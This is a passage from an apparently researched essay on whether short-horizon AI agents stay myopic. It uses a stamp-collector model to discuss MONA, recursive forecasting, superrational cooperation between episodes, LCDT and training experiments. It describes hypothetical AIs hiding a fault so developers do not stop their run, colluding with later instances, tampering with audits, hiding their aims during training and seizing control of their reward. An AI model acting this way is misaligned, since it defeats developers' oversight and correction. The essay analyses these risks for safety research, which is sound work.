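AI agents may also be able to abandon a bad reputation easily. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model a market in which an agent can cheat its customers and start again from a penalized position, perhaps under a new identity. A better reputation attracts more business, which makes honesty more valuable but also increases the amount an agent can take by cheating. If the agent can restart easily and rebuild its record quickly, reputation alone may not keep it honest. Gatta and colleagues therefore add a stake, a deposit the agent forfeits if it cheats, but they warn that large stakes can make honest work more expensive and change how much effort the agent puts into it.

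A stake is another narrow substitute for patience, but whether a short-sighted agent will offer one depends on which day the stake comes from. If the collector had to deposit 50 of today's stamps to receive the trader's 30, it would be 20 stamps worse off at midnight and would decline. It would agree to pledge a delivery of 60 stamps due tomorrow, because that takes away none of today's stamps. Tomorrow's collector would then rather hand over the 50 it owes than lose the 60.

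### Judges who reward far-sighted plans

The collector could also earn stamps today from a judge who scores its plans by their likely results. *Non-myopia stories*, which credits the argument to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives the example of an AI that adds one software feature per episode. A programmer scores each feature by guessing how many new users it will bring. The AI learns to simulate what would happen after the release and count the new users. If its counts match the programmer's guesses, training reinforces the habit, and the AI chooses features for the users they will bring long after the episode ends.

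The post concludes that the AI now has long-term goals. That seems too quick, because an AI that wants only today's score would run the same simulations. The two kinds of AI act differently when the programmer judging them is wrong. Suppose the programmer expects one feature to bring 1,000 users and another to bring 600, but the AI can tell that the true figures are 200 and 800. An AI that wants the score builds the first feature, and an AI that wants users builds the second. Training that rewards the programmer's guess favours the AI that wants the score in such cases, and it rewards both equally when the guess is accurate.

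The argument can be put mathematically. Let M(s, a) be the judge's score for taking action a in situation s, and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in it. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of R over all future steps then ranks its actions exactly as M does. So for any training scheme that rewards only the judge's immediate score, there is an ordinary long-term scheme that favours the same behaviour, as long as the AI can't tamper with the training.

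Suppose a judge scores the collector's plan for today by the stamps it should produce over two days, with γ = 1. Building the press scores 60 + 10,000 = 10,060, and ordinary collecting scores 100 + 100 = 200. The best scores available tomorrow are 10,000 with the press and 100 without it. Subtracting these from today's scores leaves rewards of 60 and 100, which are the stamps produced today. An AI that maximizes only today's score will build the press, as would an AI that maximizes stamps over two days.

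A distant result can earn a reward today only if the overseer foresees it. MONA is an attempt to deal with multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes several steps to score well in a way its developers didn't intend (Filan, 2025). Suppose the collector could open a second account today to count the same stamps twice tomorrow. Training on two days of reward would reinforce both steps once the trick worked. Under MONA, the reward for opening the account depends only on how good the overseer thinks that action is, and an overseer who sees no point in a second account won't reward it.

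Critics reply that a judge with enough foresight to train a very capable AI may also have enough to be manipulated by it. One example from an online discussion is an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the judge has to predict the later ones. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda in it may sway the judge, who then rewards the plan from the start. If the prediction is too vague to sway the judge, it may also be too vague for scoring early work on other long projects, such as designing a rocket part that nobody will need for months.

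Defenders of immediate approval answered that a human would disapprove of a visibly alarming step, and that a dangerous plan needs many separate approvals. Critics doubted that these approvals would be independent, since the same misjudgement could cause all of them.

Predicting the long run to score well today is possible in principle, but it may not be the most efficient way to do so. According to *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, an AI could reason extensively about distant consequences solely to work out which action an idealized process of human deliberation would choose, without aiming at those consequences. A participant in another discussion objected that an AI able to understand distant consequences is liable to start pursuing them. The reply was that this is likely by default but not inevitable.

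Wanting the long-run result could save some thinking. Suppose the software AI has an hour to choose a feature. Forecasting a candidate's users takes six minutes, and forecasting the programmer's opinion takes another six. The AI can compare ten candidates by users alone, or five by their score. If the programmer is nearly always right, the best of ten will usually score higher than the best of five.

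But the AI can rank features by users without caring about users. It can treat the ranking as a rule of thumb and drop it when it learns that the programmer has a blind spot. Wanting users would help only if keeping the rule separate from the goal took time, or if the AI kept interrupting itself to check the rule. The saving would be small, and the AI would have to weigh it against the risk that its new self would sacrifice today's score for a feature it could finish next month. An AI that chooses its own modifications would therefore rarely make itself want users.

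Training doesn't make that comparison. It may produce the goal "get more users" because that is simpler than "get a high estimate of users from the programmer" and the difference may seldom affect the reward. Carlsmith thinks goals that extend beyond the episode are more likely when episodes are long, and also when short episodes are designed to produce long-term optimization.

### Building something patient for a buyer

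In the cases so far, the collector has had to choose whether to change itself to earn these rewards. It could instead earn them by building something patient for someone else.

Suppose a customer offers 20 stamps today for a program that will manage a stamp fund well for ten years, and tests each program on a simulated decade. A program with a midnight cut-off would fail because it would spend everything on the first day, but a patient program would pass. If the collector could have gained 12 stamps in the time it takes to build a patient program, G = 20 − 12 = 8, so it builds a program with a horizon ten years longer than its own.

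The collector is as short-sighted as before, so in one sense the change doesn't make it more patient. But this is another way its short horizon fails to be reflectively stable, since the collector loses nothing if the customer puts the program in charge of its work after midnight.

The collector would object to interference this afternoon. A patient program with access to the collector's account might start spending the collector's stamps on a press before midnight, so the collector would willingly take a minute to block the program's access until then.

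The customer's test matters here as much as the trader's inspection did. The collector builds a program that really cares about the next ten years only if that is the cheapest option that passes. A fixed set of trading rules might pass at half the cost, and so might a program that recognizes the test and looks far-sighted only during it.

A short-horizon language model can be hard to separate from the patient agent it creates, because it may create that agent by simulating it. *Non-myopia stories* imagines asking a powerful model how Elon Musk would run a business. To answer well, the model must simulate someone with long-term plans, and if the simulation could run indefinitely, it would pursue those plans. The post points out that jailbreak prompts already lead models to break the rules of their later safety training in order to continue a text more faithfully. In the Musk example, the model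 would have taken on long-term goals to do the short-term job of producing the next piece of text. Whether it kept those goals would depend on whether anything ended the simulation.

### Chains of short forecasts

*Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that Redwood Research published in April 2026, suggests a way to get useful long-term work out of an AI that cares only about near-term reward. It begins with an imaginary AI, Requiem, which in August 2032 makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. When users ask it about the presidential election on 7 November, its answer is more polished than its short-term forecasts but turns out to be much worse. In training, Requiem's developers always rewarded it soon after it answered, so they could check only forecasts whose outcomes were known within about a month. They graded longer ones by how good they looked, and Requiem learned to make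 them look good.

Arun's solution is to replace the one long forecast with three short ones:

- On 7 August, the developers ask what the AI will say on 7 September about what it will say on 7 October about the election.
- On 7 September, they ask what it will say on 7 October, and use the answer to score the August forecast.
- On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use the answer to score the September forecast.
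- On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

The AI never has to wait more than a month for its reward, and honesty should be its best strategy. In October, when it makes its last forecast, it scores best by giving its true probability that a candidate will win. Suppose that in September it expects new polls to move its October answer to either 70% or 40%, with equal chances. If its reward falls with the square of its error, its best answer in September is 55%, which misses by 15 points either way, for an average squared error of 225. An answer of 70% would be right half the time and 30 points off the other half, for an average of 450. 55% is also its true probability in September that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies in August.

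The October AI has its own incentive to avoid any mistake it can recognize, so the September AI would probably not do better by predicting such a mistake.

The method resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique in which an AI adjusts each estimate towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) is the next one, r is any reward received in between and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election example, r is zero until the result is known and γ is 1, so the AI moves its August forecast toward its September one. Temporal difference learning mainly teaches an AI to make better estimates. Arun assumes that the AI can already forecast well, and wants to give it a reason to try, so the method might work even before any training.

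No AI in the chain becomes patient. The September AI already gets the most reward it can by forecasting October honestly, so caring about November would add nothing. But the chain as a whole still produces a forecast for November. One commenter called the proposal a way to build a far-sighted system from short-sighted parts, and asked whether that was meant to be good for safety or dangerous. As long as the AI only answers questions, the result seems much narrower than patience, because the chain forecasts the election without a preference about who wins.

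Another commenter suggested training the AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends but before the present, since developers can check those forecasts immediately. This could make the AI better at long forecasts, but it might not motivate an AI like Requiem to answer a question about the real future if it knows that nobody can check the answer for three months.

Arun describes several ways the chain could fail. Without a true result at the end, the AI can give any answers that agree with one another, such as 50% every month, and never make an error. The true result also has to come from an uncorrupted source. If the question is whether misaligned AIs will take over, the last AI in the chain might expect those AIs to control its reward and answer to please them, and the AIs before it would predict that answer. Arun recommends using the method mainly for events that resolve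 well before any takeover. Developers could also ask about measurable warning signs, such as safeguards starting to fail, but these would have to appear at least one reward horizon before the takeover.

The AI could also accurately forecast a poor measurement. Suppose developers ask which auditing technique will best detect misaligned AIs, and measure success on test models they have deliberately made misaligned. The AI then has a reason to recommend whatever technique works on the test models, even if that technique would miss real misalignment.

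Some forecasts can come true because people believe them. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask an AI whether their competitors will stay cautious. The AI predicts a race, each company decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and the race happens. This can happen with any method of forecasting, but Arun expects it to be much harder to prevent if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts.

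The AI also has to believe that it will be rewarded. If it suspects that it is only in a test and will get no reward, it may go back to writing whatever looks good, so developers need a record of keeping their word to AIs. This reverses the roles in the credible promise, because the short-sighted party must now trust the other. Arun thinks the method might work almost as well if the AI expects a reward only some of the time.

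Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose the AI is biased toward optimism and raises each answer 2 points above the one that would score best. If the true probability is 50%, it answers 52% in October. In September it expects that 52% and answers 54%, and in August it answers 56%. A direct forecast in August would have been only 2 points too high. The bias grows by a constant amount at each step with a squared-error score, but it can grow exponentially with a logarithmic score. An error from lack of skill is added only once, because the AI has no reason to add to it at every step. Continued training should also reduce the bias, since each step produces an error that training can correct.

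The chain is least reliable when developers use its forecasts as a target, for example by training another AI to do whatever the forecaster predicts will look safe in an audit. That AI could learn to tamper with the audit. The forecaster might also collude with its own later instances to make rewards easier to get. Arun is uncertain how serious this risk is, because it seems hard to shape the world by repeatedly answering the same question, though an influential forecaster would have more opportunity to do so.

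## Cooperation between one episode and the next

A trader, a customer or a judge can reward a short-horizon agent today for work that benefits someone later. Short-horizon agents might also help their successors without any reward, because the agents are alike and each expects the others to choose as it does.

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) illustrates this with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in its current episode and −10 in the next. For the stamp collectors, pushing the button would give today's collector one more stamp and tomorrow's collector ten fewer. Each collector cares only about its own day and would normally have 100 stamps by midnight. Pushing therefore looks like an easy choice for today's collector, which would end the day with 101.

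But yesterday's collector had the same button, and today's may have lost ten stamps to it. If the two could have made a deal, today's collector would have agreed to leave the button alone on condition that yesterday's did too. They can't talk to each other, but today's collector can reason that yesterday's ran nearly the same program and faced nearly the same problem. So if it pushes, yesterday's collector probably pushed, and if it doesn't, yesterday's probably didn't:

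Both push: 100 + 1 − 10 = 91

Neither pushes: 100

Xu and Hubinger give 9 stamps as the amount by which leaving the button alone looks better. This is the ten stamps the collector infers it was spared, minus the one it gives up by not pressing the button. It isn't a profit, because the collector still ends the day with its usual 100 stamps. Cooperating because similar agents will decide the same way is called superrationality.

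The resemblance doesn't have to be close. Suppose the collector thinks there is a 60% chance that yesterday's collector pushed if it pushes itself, and a 45% chance if it doesn't. It then expects 101 − 6 = 95 stamps from pushing and 100 − 4.5 = 95.5 from not pushing. Not pushing is better whenever the gap between the two probabilities is above 10 percentage points. For the printing press, which takes 40 stamps from today's collector and gives tomorrow's 10,000, a gap above 0.4 points is enough.

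Xu and Hubinger use the button as a simple model of deception in training, where an AI gives up reward now for something later. They suggest that the later benefit could be a small chance of release, which the AI values very highly, or survival, since an AI that reveals its aims may trigger a large update.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

The first collector in the chain has no predecessor. It gets 101 stamps if it pushes and 100 if it doesn't, so it loses a stamp by cooperating. *Non-myopia stories* notes that it might cooperate anyway if it isn't sure that it is the first. But if every collector knows its place in the chain, cooperation can break down, starting with the first collector. The second collector knows that the first one pushed, so its ten stamps are gone whatever it does, and it pushes too. The third collector can work this out and push for the same reason, as can those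 after it.

The reasoning also depends on the collector not knowing what its predecessor did. If it counts its stamps in the morning and finds ten missing, it no longer learns anything about yesterday from its own choice. It will have 91 stamps if it pushes and 90 if it doesn't. The printing press is an even clearer case, because the collector can see whether yesterday's collector built one.

Cooperating is rational even then under some decision theories. An agent using updateless decision theory, for example, follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Xu and Hubinger expect agents that use this theory, or the related functional decision theory, to accept such deals.

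A collector that leaves the button alone for this reason behaves like a patient one, but it still gives tomorrow's stamps no weight. If it learned that yesterday's collector had been an unrelated program, it would push the button at once, while a patient collector would still leave it alone. It also has no reason to become patient, because leaving the button alone is as good evidence about what happened yesterday as becoming patient would be. It expects 100 stamps either way, so G = 0.

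### What a causal agent could gain by rewriting itself

Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action causes, and today's collector can't affect what yesterday's collector did. If yesterday's collector pushed, today's gets 91 stamps by pushing and 90 by refraining. If yesterday's collector refrained, today's gets 101 by pushing and 100 by refraining. A causal collector gains one stamp by pushing in either case.

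Xu and Hubinger claim that an agent that uses causal decision theory won't keep using it. The theory does worse than updateless and functional decision theory on many decision problems, so they expect the agent to rewrite itself to accept deals of this kind.

This doesn't follow for the button. Suppose at nine in the morning the collector considers turning itself into an agent that cooperates with its predecessors. The rewrite can't change yesterday. It only makes the collector leave the button alone today, so G = −1. A long line of cooperative collectors would do better than a line of causal ones, but no single causal collector can put itself in such a line. It could make all its successors cooperative, but they would benefit only from the day after tomorrow onwards, when it no longer cares.

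A rewrite can pay if somebody else's decision comes later, depends on the rewrite, and affects today's stamps. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A predictor inspects the collector at noon and puts 50 stamps in a closed box if it predicts that the collector will take only that box. An open box next to it holds one stamp. Once the predictor has finished, a causal collector takes both boxes, because that always gets it one more stamp. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty. But at eleven, before the inspection, the collector can still influence the prediction by rewriting itself to take only the closed box:

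V(change) = 100 + 50 = 150

V(stay) = 100 + 1 = 101

So G = 49 at eleven. At one o'clock the same rewrite would have G = −1, because its only effect would be to make the collector leave the open box behind.

Copies made later in the day work in much the same way. Suppose the collector will split into two copies at noon. Before the split, it counts both copies' stamps as its own, but afterwards each copy will care only about its own total. Each copy can push a button that gives it one stamp and takes ten from the other. If both are causal agents, both push, and they lose a total of 18 stamps. If the collector rewrites itself before noon, both copies will leave their buttons alone, so G = 18. A copy that rewrote itself after the split would change only its own behaviour and end up with one stamp fewer.

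Xu and Hubinger's other example gives an agent two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the present agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the present agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. Stopping seems best for an agent that already exists, but its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, deferring improves its chances of existing. This is a version of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which an agent pays because a prediction that it would pay could have benefited it in other circumstances.

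Today's causal collector gains nothing by deferring to its predecessor, whose decision has already been made. It could gain by setting up a successor that defers to it, provided that the ten stamps arrive today because of a forecast that the successor will push the button. In that case, G = 10. If the stamps arrive only when the successor pushes the button tomorrow, they come after midnight and G = 0.

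Xu and Hubinger's claim therefore holds for some problems but not for their own first example. Even where it holds, the collector doesn't need to become patient. A rule such as "take only the closed box if a predictor inspects me after eleven this morning" brings in all 50 stamps without leading the collector to build a printing press.

### A deliberately limited decision theory

Xu and Hubinger propose looking for what they call a dumb decision theory, which would make an agent bad at cooperating in these ways. They ask that such an agent should:

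- Defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate), and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
- Try to cheat on deals with agents it can't communicate with, by pretending to be a cooperator and then reneging, and be unable to bind itself in advance.
- Never be uncertain about which agent it is.
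- Never accept a counterfactual mugging.
- Never turn itself into an agent without these properties, or build one.

They judge that causal decision theory has the first, second and fourth properties and possibly the third, but not the fifth. It seems doubtful that an agent that can edit its own code has the second. A causal collector that installs an instruction to pay a trader tomorrow has bound itself in advance, so it keeps the second property only if something stops it from violating the fifth.

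The fifth property is Yudkowsky's reflective stability, applied to a way of making decisions. The other four describe how the agent chooses, and one can at least imagine a rule that produces them, but the fifth describes only the result the designers want. An agent whose rule is to maximize today's stamps will violate it whenever a predictor or a trader gives it enough stamps in return.

One commenter felt a sense of doom at the idea of controlling AIs that surpass people in many important ways by keeping them dumb in others, and guessed that giving an AI these properties would be about as hard as aligning it. The person who replied said that such an agent need not be stupid by its own standards and might think agents that make these deals are throwing utility away, but conceded that the agents that make the deals will get more utility in the decision problems agents actually meet.

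### An agent that thinks it can't influence anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a specific rule called "lonely causal decision theory". The agent starts with an ordinary causal model of the world. Before deciding, it cuts the last link in every path from its decision to a decision by any other agent, including its own later selves. It then uses a forecast of those decisions that doesn't depend on what it does now.

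An LCDT collector pushes the button because it sees no way for its choice to affect yesterday. It also sees no point in most of the rewrites that appeal to a causal collector, because it expects its instruction to have no effect on whether the trader hands over 30 stamps. If it classes the predictor as an agent, it expects the instruction to have no effect on the predictor at noon either.

The post's basic test of self-modification is an imitation problem. A human takes one action with probability ¼ and another with probability ¾, and the agent scores 1 if it picks the same action as the human. Before picking, the agent can choose which algorithm it will use. Ideally, it keeps its current algorithm and picks the likelier action, for an expected score of 0.75. A causal agent has no reason to change its algorithm, because it already picks the likelier action.

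In a harder version, the agent must imitate HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a human answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The agent can also alter its own internal model of these humans. A causal agent does so, for example by making the modelled humans always give the same answer, which is easy to match. An LCDT agent doesn't believe it can influence the modelled humans or its own later choice, so it sees nothing to gain from altering the model. The post assumes that it will therefore take the easiest option and leave the model unchanged.

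The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Indifference makes the trait reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, as with a change that will make the collector patient after midnight. In one respect, LCDT does worse than causal decision theory. In the imitation problem, a causal agent would refuse an algorithm that picks the rarer action, because its expected score would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. An LCDT agent treats its later choice as fixed, so it rates both algorithms equally.

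Like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, an LCDT collector wouldn't expect becoming patient in the morning to change what it does that afternoon, so it wouldn't foresee losing 40 stamps.

A small change to the agent can also remove this indifference. In a variant called LCDT[1], the agent can see the effects of its decision on the next agent in a path but not on later ones. This agent modifies itself in every problem that allows self-modification except the basic imitation problem.

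LCDT doesn't shorten an agent's horizon, either. According to the post, an LCDT agent may start a paperclip factory and assign some probability to its later self carrying on the work. An LCDT collector that valued tomorrow's stamps could build a self-running printing press, because no other agent's decision lies between the press and the stamps. It would still need the midnight cut-off to stay short-sighted about time.

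This design has serious drawbacks. The agent can't see any use in asking a person to open a door. One commenter pointed out that if a person supplies its reward, the agent will consider a random policy as good as any other, since it doesn't believe that its behaviour affects that person. The post mainly suggests using such agents as faithful simulators. The design also works only if the agent recognizes which parts of its model are agents. If it models a human as a collection of mechanical parts, it cuts no links, and the design doesn't stop it from deceiving them.

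### Learners that played against their past selves

Training can produce cooperation between episodes without any reasoning about similar agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had simple learning programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent was the program's own previous move. The rewards were:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
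|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the learner 0.5 immediately and loses it 1 at the next step, so this is a milder version of the button. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so each learner considered only its immediate reward. Such a learner should always defect, and the experiment tested which learning methods would make it do so.

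| Learning method | Outer selection loop | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | Almost never learned to cooperate |
| REINFORCE | Population-based training | Often cooperated, given large populations and short intervals |
| REINFORCE | A second REINFORCE process that rewards the total over the last T steps | Cooperated only if T was above 1 |
| Q-learning | None | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs |

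REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. Q-learning instead estimates each action's value, here as the average reward the action has earned so far. The learner usually takes the action with the higher average but sometimes tries one at random.

Those averages can mislead the learner. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner in the habit of cooperating has usually cooperated the time before too, so cooperating usually earns it 0. When it starts to defect, it earns 0.5 the first time and −0.5 each time after that, so the average for defecting soon falls and it goes back to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both averages hovered around −0.07. The learner in effect unknowingly treats its cooperation as a sign that it cooperated last time, much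 as the superrational collector does knowingly.

The result depended on an unusual start. Krueger and colleagues gave each Q-learner an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −0.5, and set its previous move to "cooperate". Q-learners that started this way were still cooperating after 50,000 steps, while those without a start of this kind always learned to defect.

Population-based training, the outer loop in the second row, trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. A learner that cooperated on the previous step starts the next one with an advantage, so the loop can favour cooperators even though each learner's own training ignores the future. Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step. A learner that switches to defecting scores 0.5 and gets copied, but on the next step it scores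 −0.5 and may be replaced.

*Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical training setup with 100 stamp collectors, in which an outer loop copies the best 50 over the worst 50 every 50 days. Suppose each collector has its own button. A collector that always pushes it gets 101 stamps on the first day and 91 on each of the other 49, for a total of 4,560. One that never pushes it gets 5,000, so the loop copies that one.

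Engineers who try many training set-ups and keep the best one are also running a kind of outer loop. Carlsmith expects this selection to be weak enough compared with gradient descent that it can be ignored when estimating how likely training is to produce an AI that schemes for long-term goals.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and one-step intervals. Swapping also ended majority cooperation among the Q-learners. It didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where an outer loop had led programs to change their users' interests faster and further.

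In these 2020 experiments, the policy in the REINFORCE test was a single number that set the chance of defecting. Such a learner can't think about its predecessors or choose to rewrite itself. The experiments are good evidence that a discount factor of zero in the training code doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they provide little evidence about what a capable AI would conclude by reasoning.

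### Why ordinary training discourages cooperation

The REINFORCE learners defected for a reason that should apply to policy-gradient training more generally. Carlsmith explains it with an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward (defect) or give 10 to the next day's agent (cooperate). If the previous agent cooperated, today's agent gets 10 by cooperating and 11 by defecting. If not, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns one more in both cases, and training compares the actions available within the day. Training doesn't credit today's agent for whatever led to a good day, so it behaves somewhat like causal decision theory.

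Carlsmith wasn't sure that this account is complete. These methods often reinforce an action according to how far its reward exceeds expectations. An agent that doesn't know which kind of day it is in might get more reward than expected on the good days, and training might then reinforce the generosity that tends to produce those days.

For a simple case, the arithmetic settles the matter. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time, so its average reward is 5.5. Measured against that average, the four possible results are:

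Good day, cooperates: 10 − 5.5 = +4.5

Good day, defects: 11 − 5.5 = +5.5

Bad day, cooperates: 0 − 5.5 = −5.5

Bad day, defects: 1 − 5.5 = −4.5

Training reinforces both actions on good days and discourages both on bad days. Over one day of each kind, cooperating comes out at −1 and defecting at +1. A run of good days can strengthen cooperation for a while, but on average training pushes towards defection, because the agent chooses today's action independently of what kind of day it is. Q-learning lacks this protection against learning to cooperate, since it averages over rewards from periods when the learner had different habits.

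So an AI that gave up reward for its successors because of superrational reasoning should lose the habit, if its training includes such choices. A commenter under *Open Problems with Myopia* drew this conclusion about present-day training, and expected that AIs that want reward won't collude if developers train them in sufficiently similar multi-agent situations. If training never offers the AI anything like the button, it never penalizes the AI for leaving the button alone. *Non-myopia stories* adds two exceptions. Training can't correct an AI that is no longer in training, and it will reinforce a deal that happens to raise the AI's reward, for instance because the deal leads the AI to hide its real aims.

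The pressure to defect is also weak when cooperating means giving up little reward. In the example above, the pressure equals the reward the agent gives up, 1 unit. If the agent gave up only 0.01, the pressure would be a hundred times weaker.

Redwood Research raises a similar doubt about whether separate actions would work together to seize control of an AI's reward. The last action would have to share the reward with the earlier ones that helped it. This resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects the traveller to pay him once they reach town. A traveller who considers only what his choice will cause has no reason to pay on arrival, so the driver leaves him there. In theory, reinforcement learning selects for agents like this traveller. But an AI that already controlled its reward could share it with its helpers while giving up almost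 nothing, so even a slight regard for them, or a habit of making good deals when they require little sacrifice, might be enough. Each helper would still be tempted to let the others take the risk of getting caught. Despite these obstacles, Redwood Research calls collusion across episodes a serious concern.

Recent work on language models has measured a related tendency, reward-seeking, which OpenAI described in July 2026 as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes tests in which researchers trained models on synthetic documents about what graders and other authorities prefer, then checked whether the models' behaviour followed those preferences. Training that rewarded cheating could make a model more reward-seeking. But the results fit both a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and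 one that seeks it for some later purpose. The tests also didn't examine whether a model would give up reward in one episode to benefit another.

Researchers could test this directly by offering a language model the button and varying what it believes about the previous episode. A causal agent would push the button regardless of its beliefs. A superrational one would refrain if it thought the same model had faced the same choice, and push if it thought an unrelated model had. A patient one would refrain in both cases, but so would a model with an aversion to pushing the button. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal.

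## Uncertainty about where the episode ends

So far the stamp collector has always known that its horizon ends at midnight. Suppose instead that it cares about the stamps it gets in its current episode but isn't sure when that episode ends. Its developers usually end the episode at midnight, but sometimes they leave it running.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the episode will still be running tomorrow morning, and a trader offers the collector 1 stamp now or 3 stamps tomorrow morning. The 3 stamps count only if the episode is still running, so their expected value is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 stamps, and the collector waits. If the chance were below one third, it would take the 1 stamp now.

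In general, each date gets a weight equal to the chance that the episode will still be running then. Even a small chance can matter a lot. The printing press takes 40 stamps from today and adds 9,900 tomorrow, so the collector will build it if the chance that the episode continues into tomorrow is above about 0.4%.

The collector's preferences are the same as before. If its developers convinced it that the episode would end at midnight, it would take the 1 stamp and leave the press alone, whereas a patient collector would still wait. A collector that cares about stamps only until midnight, regardless of when the episode ends, would also take the 1 stamp, because leaving the episode running doesn't extend that deadline.

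This rule assumes the collector can't affect when the episode ends. If the collector could raise the chance of continuing from 40% to 60%, for instance by hiding a fault that would make its developers stop the run, it would gain 0.2 × 100 = 20 stamps on average. So an uncertain end can also give a short-horizon agent a reason to prolong its episode.

### A random end works like a discount

If there is a 10% chance every night that the episode will end, the chance that it is still running is 0.9 after one night, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. These are the weights of an agent that discounts at a constant factor of 0.9 a day. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, write the risk of ending as a constant rate λ, which gives

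s(t) = e^(−λt) = γ^t

where s(t) is the chance that the episode is still running at time t. The discount factor γ is then the chance that it continues for one more step. A high risk brings γ close to 0 and makes the agent act short-sightedly, and a risk near zero makes it act far-sightedly.

The collector may also be unsure how large the risk is. Suppose it thinks the nightly risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The episode's chance of surviving one night is then the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. After two nights it is the average of 0.81 and 0.25, or 0.53. After ten nights it is about 17%, compared with under 3% for a collector that is sure the nightly risk is 30%. The weights fall more slowly as the delay grows, because an episode that lasts ten nights is almost certainly one with the low risk.

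Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a stranger who offers someone $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today, because the stranger might break the promise. But if the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day for the larger sum, because a stranger who is still keeping the promise after a year probably won't break it the next day.

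Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this kind of doubt can produce a hyperbolic curve. If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, then averaging over all the possible rates gives

s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

For k = 1 per day, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the same as for the hyperbolic collector that wanted to bind its later self. Other beliefs about the risk lead to different discount curves.

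### Why this collector doesn't want to bind itself

The two collectors are indistinguishable on Monday. They differ on Tuesday because the uncertain collector has learned that the episode didn't end overnight. That makes a low risk more likely, so it revises its weights. On Monday it gave the episode a 1/2 chance of reaching Tuesday and a 1/3 chance of reaching Wednesday. Now that the episode has reached Tuesday, its chance of reaching Wednesday is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

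| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either collector, on Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Hyperbolic collector, on Tuesday | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Uncertain collector, on Tuesday | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The uncertain collector's weights have all doubled, so their ratios are the same as on Monday. If it can have 16 stamps on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, it values them at 8 and 10 on Monday and at 16 and 20 on Tuesday, so it plans to wait and then does. The hyperbolic collector would have to freeze its weights to stick to that plan, but the uncertain collector gets the same frozen weights by learning that it is still running, so it would gain nothing by binding its later self.

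Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a general version of this. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, sticks to its plans if and only if its underlying time preference is exponential. This holds for any pattern in the risk of ending, such as zero until midnight, 60% at midnight and tiny after that.

The word "hyperbolic" has obscured this difference. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) write in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that some researchers use it to compare two decisions, such as choosing between today and tomorrow and choosing between day 365 and day 366. Others use it for a single decision that a person reconsiders as the dates approach. In February, for example, most people might prefer seven hours of tax work on 1 April to eight hours on 15 April, but want to postpone it when April comes. An unknown risk that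 the task will disappear can't explain that reversal, because each week the task remains suggests that the risk is low, which makes postponing it less attractive.

A single round of questions can't show whether an AI has a reason to change its own discounting. Researchers would have to ask the AI on Monday about Tuesday and Wednesday, then ask again on Tuesday. Halevy pointed out that all the human experiments he knew of took place at a single point in time.

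Learning can also make an agent change its mind without any conflict between its earlier and later selves. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but ripen later, and either fruit might ripen early. As time passes and nothing ripens, the bird may switch to the raspberries.

Here is a version with stamps. There is a 20% chance each hour that the episode will end. The collector can reserve one of two parcels, and can swap as long as neither has arrived:

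- A parcel of 20 stamps comes after one hour with a chance of 20%, and otherwise after two.
- A parcel of 25 stamps has a 20% chance of coming after each of the first three hours, and otherwise comes after four.

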